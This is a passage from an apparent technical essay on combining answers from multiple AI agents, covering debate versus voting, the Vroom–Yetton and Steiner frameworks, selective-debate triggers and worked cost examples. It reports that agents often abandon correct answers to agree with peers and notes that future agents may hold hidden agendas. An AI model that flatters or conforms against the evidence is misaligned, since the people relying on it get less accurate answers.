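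If a remedy halves both the switches from right answers to wrong ones and the switches from wrong to right, it halves the effect of discussion on accuracy, good or bad. To make discussion more accurate, a remedy has to prevent more harmful switches than helpful ones, so builders should measure both on questions with known answers. If a remedy works only by making agents ignore each other, the first vote would give the same result with less computation.

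### What is known about the cause

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and the developer trains it to produce responses that score well. People often like agreement, so this can reward a model for agreeing with them. Yao and colleagues and Bertalanič and Fortuna both suggest that the habit carries over from users to other agents. This is plausible, but neither group compared a model before and after such training, nor did Pappu and colleagues, who suspected the same cause.

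Training seems to matter. When their peers were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned far fewer correct answers than Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size. Weng and colleagues point to differences in training data and alignment methods, but say that developers disclose too little to identify the cause.

Larger models were generally more independent in that study. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no relation between capability and conformity among its eight models, so stronger models alone may not solve the problem.

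Some of the behaviour may also come from the instructions. The debate prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for an "updated answer". A model that changes its answer may be doing what the user seems to want rather than trying to please its peers. GPT-4o switched at different rates when asked to answer again and when asked to reconsider, which shows that wording alone can affect how often an agent switches. Builders can easily test this by telling agents that keeping their answer is just as acceptable as changing it.

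## Choosing the procedure by the situation

A mixed team scored twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam when it discussed the questions as when it voted, but in another experiment discussion lowered accuracy on common-sense questions for all ten teams. A builder therefore has to choose a procedure that suits the task. Many management researchers, facing the same problem with human groups, adopted contingency theory, which holds that no way of organising a group is best in every situation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose applying this theory to AI agents that hand tasks to one another.

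### The Vroom–Yetton model

In their 1973 book *Leadership and Decision-Making*, Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton asked how much say a manager should give subordinates in a particular decision. They distinguished five procedures, each with a rough counterpart among AI agents.

| Procedure | What the manager does | Counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | Uses the information already at hand | One agent answers |
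| Ask for facts | Collects facts from subordinates, then decides | One agent gathers the others' facts and answers |
| Consult separately | Hears each subordinate's suggestions in private, then decides | A judge reads independent answers |
| Consult together | Hears the suggestions in a meeting, then decides | A judge rules after a discussion |
| Agree as a group | Chairs a meeting and accepts what the group agrees on | Agents talk until they agree |

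To choose among them, the manager works through a decision tree of up to seven yes-or-no questions.

1. Are some solutions better than others?
2. Does the manager have enough information to decide well?
3. Is the problem structured, so that the manager knows which facts are missing and who has them?
4. Does the decision depend on subordinates accepting it?
5. Would they accept a decision that the manager made alone?
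6. Do they share the organisation's goals in this matter?
7. Are they likely to disagree about the best solution?

Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps mislabelling medicines at night, and its manager, who works days, wants to redesign the night routine. Some routines are clearly safer than others (question 1). The manager has never worked nights (question 2), which rules out deciding alone. Nobody knows the cause, so the manager can't tell which facts to ask for (question 3). The pharmacists need to hear each other's accounts, which rules out both asking them for facts and consulting them separately.

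The night pharmacists could easily ignore a new routine and would resent having one imposed on them (questions 4 and 5). They do want fewer mistakes (question 6), so the manager can trust them with the decision, and the model prescribes reaching agreement as a group. Question 7 can't change the result, because the procedures it might exclude have already been ruled out. If the pharmacists cared mainly about shorter shifts, leaving the decision to them would put safety at risk, so the manager should consult them as a group and then decide.

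In other cases several procedures remain acceptable. The manager then picks the one that gives subordinates the least say if time is short, or the most say if the aim is to train them.

Vroom and Arthur Jago revised the model in *The New Leadership* (1988). They used twelve questions, most with five possible answers instead of two, and added questions about severe time limits, the distance between subordinates and what subordinates know. They also replaced the rules that excluded procedures outright with formulas, so the revised model can rank all five procedures. A decision's effectiveness is its quality plus the commitment it attracts, minus a penalty for delay. Its overall value is its effectiveness minus the working time it takes, plus what subordinates learn from taking part.

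### How well the model held up

In 1978 Vroom and Jago published a test of the model in which 96 managers described 181 of their own past decisions, some successful and some not. Of the decisions made with a procedure the model allowed, 68% had succeeded, compared with 22% of the others.

Richard Field criticised this kind of evidence in 1979 because managers who remember a success may also remember having consulted people properly. He also thought the model needlessly complicated and offered a much shorter rule. Under his rule, the manager lets the group reach its own agreement if the group's acceptance of the decision is essential but doubtful, and if its members share the organisation's goals or the quality of the solution is unimportant. In all other cases the manager consults the members as a group. The resulting procedure is always one that the 1973 model allows, but it is often slower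 than necessary.

In his own laboratory test (1982), which did not depend on memory, Field had 276 business students solve problems in groups of four under the different procedures. Their decisions were more effective when the model allowed the procedure they used. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, however. In a 1990 field study, Field and Robert House collected reports from managers and their subordinates, and only the managers' reports supported the model. Tjosvold, Wedley and Field (1986) also studied managers and found that success depended more on how openly people argued over opposing views than on whether the manager had followed the model.

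In Vroom and Jago's 2007 review, procedures that the model allowed succeeded 62% of the time across six studies, compared with 37% for the others. Matching the procedure to the situation probably helps human groups, but by less than the first test suggested.

### Which questions carry over to AI agents

Who holds the information matters at least as much for AI agents. The evacuation task showed that a vote fails when each agent has only part of the evidence. Structure matters too, because a builder can collect the missing facts in one prompt only if they know which facts are missing. Otherwise, the agents have to question each other. Time also matters because a discussion takes longer than a vote.

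The need for commitment mostly does not carry over from human groups to AI agents, because a program carries out the winning answer whether or not the other agents agreed with it. Agents also learn nothing lasting from taking part unless a developer trains them on a record of it. Without the questions about acceptance, two procedures remain for the pharmacy case, and the quicker one is to hold a discussion and let a judge decide.

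Whether agents share goals could become important when choosing a procedure. Tomašev and colleagues write that most agents today arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for different users and organisations. If agents have competing interests, a builder should not rely on their agreement to make a decision.

The same paper lists features of a task that Vroom and Yetton did not ask about, including how easily someone can verify the result and whether the task's effects can be undone. Deleting a database calls for stricter checks than drafting an email, because only the draft can be undone. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test it.

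The Vroom–Yetton model also has two gaps for this purpose. None of its five procedures is a vote, and it does not account for differences in the subordinates' competence.

### Steiner's task types

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks first by whether a group can divide them into parts, then by how the members' contributions combine.

| Type | What determines the result | Example with AI agents |
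|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the contributions | Pooling lists of ideas |
| Disjunctive | One member's solution | A mathematics problem |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | A chain of steps that must all succeed |
| Compensatory | The average | Numerical estimates |
| Discretionary | Whatever rule the group chooses | A panel with adjustable weights |

Fortuna and Bertalanič, who applied this scheme to language models, note that the type describes how a system combines its agents' work and is not fixed by the question. Repairing software is conjunctive if five agents each do one step in sequence. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds only 59% of the time. The same repair is disjunctive if five agents each attempt all of it and the system keeps one attempt.

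Steiner wrote that a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process. For a disjunctive task, the potential is how often at least one member has the right answer. A group reaches that potential only if it recognises the right answer whenever a member has it.

### When one correct member is enough

Patrick Laughlin studied when groups recognise a correct answer. He placed tasks on a scale from intellective, where an answer can be shown to be right, to judgmental, where it can't. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable.

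- The group agrees on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who are wrong understand enough to recognise a right answer when they see it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show why.

On mathematics problems, which usually meet all four, one correct member tends to be enough for the group to answer correctly ("truth wins"). On tasks such as verbal analogies, a correct member usually needs support from a second ("truth supported wins"). On judgment questions, groups tend to follow the majority. The table shows the results of each pattern for a group of five whose members make independent errors.

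| Each member's accuracy | Truth wins | Truth supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

Under the third condition, demonstrability depends on the listeners as well as the question, because a weak model may not understand a proof that convinces a strong one.

In a June 2026 experiment with GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to construct sets of four peer answers to MMLU-Pro questions, then measured how often an agent was right after seeing them.

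| Correct peers | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer rarely prevailed against three wrong ones, and most of the gain came when a second peer was correct. This is far from "truth wins", where one correct member is enough for the group to reach the right answer. On questions like these, discussion among such agents will tend to confirm the majority.

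If a program can check answers, the system does not need a vote or a debate. It can test each agent's answer and keep one that passes. It is then right whenever at least one agent is, which is the upper limit for any method that chooses among their answers.

### Agents that act over many steps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether the best arrangement depends on the task. The test compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that required many steps and tools. It used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The table gives average success rates for two kinds of team.

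| Task | Single agent | Agents debate | Coordinator directs agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The best arrangement varied by task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, so teams spent their budget dividing up work that one agent could finish in three moves. Both results fit Steiner's first distinction, between tasks that a group can divide and tasks it can't. Giving teams and single agents the same budget also contributed, since it left each team member with fewer steps than an agent working alone.

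Much of the gain in finance therefore comes from dividing the work among agents, which is a different problem from choosing among several answers to one question. The study also has no voting condition. Its "independent" team, which did worst in Minecraft at 17.0%, joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues use a statistical model of 260 combinations of task, model and team to derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this number is weaker than it looks, because the number depends on an estimated effect of team size that is indistinguishable from zero. The term that directly tests whether teams help less on easier tasks also loses its statistical support once the analysis allows for there being only six tasks. Two of the six tasks break the rule. Debate helped slightly in office work,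 where single agents already scored 62.9%, and a coordinator lowered success on command-line tasks from 34.4% to 27.8%. The rule did match 94% of 16 combinations in the two benchmarks on software and command-line work, though each team was tested on only 20 problems.

The statistical model also correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. These came from the same six tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work on a new one. Its predictions of success rates were poor for a task that was not in the data used to fit it. A builder with a new task would learn more from running a small trial than from using the model.

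### Discussing only some questions

The main lesson of the newer work is to use discussion sparingly for questions with short answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent samples, across 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever there was room to improve, but it had no advantage over the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

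Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, counted what debate did to individual answers. On medical exam questions, it corrected 11.9% of all answers and spoiled 6.6%, raising accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9% at six times the token cost. If a system had debated only the questions where this would help, it would have reached 88.5%. More generally, if a system sends a share $d$ of questions to discussion, and discussion corrects a fraction $c$ of those and spoils a fraction $s$, accuracy changes by

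$$d\,(c - s).$$

A good trigger picks questions where $c$ is well above $s$. Researchers have tried several.

The simplest trigger for debate is disagreement between the agents' initial answers. In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B answer separately. If the models agreed, the process ended there. Otherwise they debated, and if they reached a deadlock or kept swapping answers, five more agents voted. The table shows what happened to the MMLU questions at each stage.

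| Settled by | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreeing | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the two | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Wider vote | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Overall accuracy was 86.3%. Making the two models debate when they already agreed doubled token use and raised accuracy by only 0.06 points, which is good evidence for stopping at agreement. However, nearly half of the system's errors were on questions where the two models had agreed at once. Skipping the debate and going straight to the wider vote lowered accuracy to 83.6% on MMLU but raised it slightly on graduate-level science. Replacing the mixed pair with two copies of one model lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

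Hao and colleagues used the same trigger with five copies of GPT-4o, which disagreed on 21% of questions. The first vote used an average of 3,500 tokens per question, and adding a full exchange on the split questions raised the average to 7,019. Holding the exchange on every question would have used roughly 20,000. When the copies reconsidered alone instead of holding an exchange, they were just as accurate and used 4,469.

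**Low confidence.** A single agent can also answer first and call in others only when it is unsure. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) was an early version of this approach. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a leading agent gave to the words of its final answer. If any was low, or the probability was spread widely over alternatives, another agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a third agent offers support.

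With Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, selective debate scored 87.2% using 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven scored 86.4% using 5,200, and a full debate scored 74.8% using 11,800. Selective debate used far fewer tokens, but its lead over the vote is only four questions in 500. The paper's proof that selective debate raises accuracy assumes that debate does no harm when none of the other agents is right, which is one of the main points in doubt.

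These two groups disagree about whether confidence is a usable signal. Yoa and colleagues found that answers in the most confident group were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers below 50% confidence. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence. The difference may be due to the kind of confidence each group measured.Yoa and colleagues used the least certain word of the answer, while Fan and colleagues examined confidence scores that models produced under various prompts. Fan and colleagues replaced confidence scores with a classifier that reads 41 features of the agent's answer and its self-criticism, such as hedging words, and they report token savings of up to 92%. They also object that setting a confidence threshold requires labelled questions, but a builder with a trial set can meet that requirement.

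### A procedure for a labelled trial set

A builder who has a few hundred questions with correct answers can measure most of the factors that determine which procedure to use. Each agent should first answer every question alone, reasoning before it answers. The builder should set aside about a third of the questions for a final test.

| Step | What to find out | What it decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
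| 1 | Can a program check answers? Does any agent lack needed facts? | Whether to use a checker, or pool facts first | Analogy with human groups, supported by experiments |
| 2 | Each agent's accuracy, overall and by subject | Whether one agent should outweigh the rest | Theorem, if errors are independent |
| 3 | Error correlation, and how often all agents are wrong | How much a vote can add | Theorems, under an assumed pattern of errors |
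| 4 | Gap between the best member and the at-least-one-correct bound | Whether any method of selection is worth trying | Theorem |
| 5 | Accuracy at each level of confidence | Whether to weight by confidence or use it as a trigger | Theorem if confidence is accurate; experiments conflict on whether it is |
| 6 | Cost of each kind of error | How many votes to require, and when to call a person | Theorem |
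| 7 | Answers corrected and spoiled when agents discuss their disagreements | Whether to deliberate | Experiments |

Step 4 can end the search early. If the bound is only a point or two above the best member, no vote or router can beat that member by more than that. A large gap is less informative, since lucky guesses raise the bound.

In step 6, costs should include the price of running the agents. Bhatt and colleagues multiply an agent's accuracy on the current subject by its overall accuracy, then divide by its price. If each agent's accuracy is the same on every subject, this score favours a 60% agent at one cent over a 90% agent at three cents (0.36 against 0.27), no matter how much a mistake costs. Adding the price to the expected cost of errors is safer. If a mistake costs a dollar, the 60% agent costs 41 cents per question and the 90% agent costs 13 cents.

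Step 7 needs a control in which each agent reconsiders alone, because Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reconsidering alone matched or beat debate among copies of one model. The trial discussions also measure demonstrability directly, by how often a lone correct agent persuades the others.

For the final test, the builder should compare the chosen procedure with the best member on the same questions. If the procedure wins on $a$ questions and loses on $b$, the standard error of the difference $a - b$ is about $\sqrt{a+b}$. With 30 wins and 18 losses, the lead is 12 questions with a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance.

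Three invented cases show how the measurements lead to different choices.

| | Adverts | Tax questions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial questions | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Accuracy of each agent | Five at 79–81% | One at 92%, four at 64–68% | 64%, 63% and 61% |
| Plain vote | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| At least one right | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 84% | 74% | 69% |
| Vote after discussing disagreements | 84% | 88% | 76% |
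| Choice | Vote | Deference | Deliberation |

**A vote** suits a publisher that uses five models from different developers to decide whether adverts comply with its policy. The models are about equally accurate, so none deserves extra weight, and the plain correlation between their errors is 0.37, low enough that a vote can help. Because the policy is vague, a model that reads it correctly can't prove that to the others. Discussion corrects 27 wrong decisions but makes 25 right ones wrong, so the publisher leaves it out.

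The publisher must still choose how many approvals to require. A fifth of adverts break the policy, and running a bad advert costs eight times as much as refusing a good one. Running an advert is therefore worthwhile only if its number of approvals is more than (0.2 × 8)/(0.8 × 1) = 2 times as likely for a good advert as for a bad one. In the trial, good adverts were 1.5 times as likely as bad ones to get exactly three approvals, and 3.6 times as likely to get exactly four, so the publisher requires four.

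**Deference.** Five agents answer whether expenses are tax-deductible, and only agent A can search the current tax code. A is right on 47 of the 54 questions where the other four all disagree with it, so even unanimous opposition is no reason to overrule it. On customs duties, another agent gets 50 of 60 questions right and A gets 47, but a three-question lead is too small to justify sending that subject to the other agent. Discussion is much more accurate than voting but less accurate than A alone, because the others sometimes talk A out of a correct answer.

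A is right on 316 of the 326 questions where it reports high confidence and on 52 of the other 74, so its confidence helps identify which answers to check. If a mistake costs $50 and a reliable accountant charges $10 to check an answer, checking is worthwhile when A is unsure, because the expected loss is about $15, but not when A is confident, because the expected loss is only about $1.50.

**Deliberation.** Three models search each of 300 contracts for the clause that breaks a given rule. No program can check the answer, but a model that finds the clause can quote it, and the others can check whether it breaks the rule. The three agree on 150 contracts and are right on 132 of them. On the 150 where they disagree, a vote with random tie-breaking gets 68 right, reconsidering alone gets 74, and discussion gets 96.

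The agents therefore vote first and discuss only the contracts on which they disagree. If each first answer costs one cent and a discussion adds six cents, the average cost per contract rises from three cents to six. Accuracy rises by 9.3 points, so each additional correct answer costs about 32 cents. The agents never discuss the 18 contracts on which all three chose the same wrong clause. If such errors are expensive, the firm also has to pay a lawyer to review a sample of the unanimous answers.
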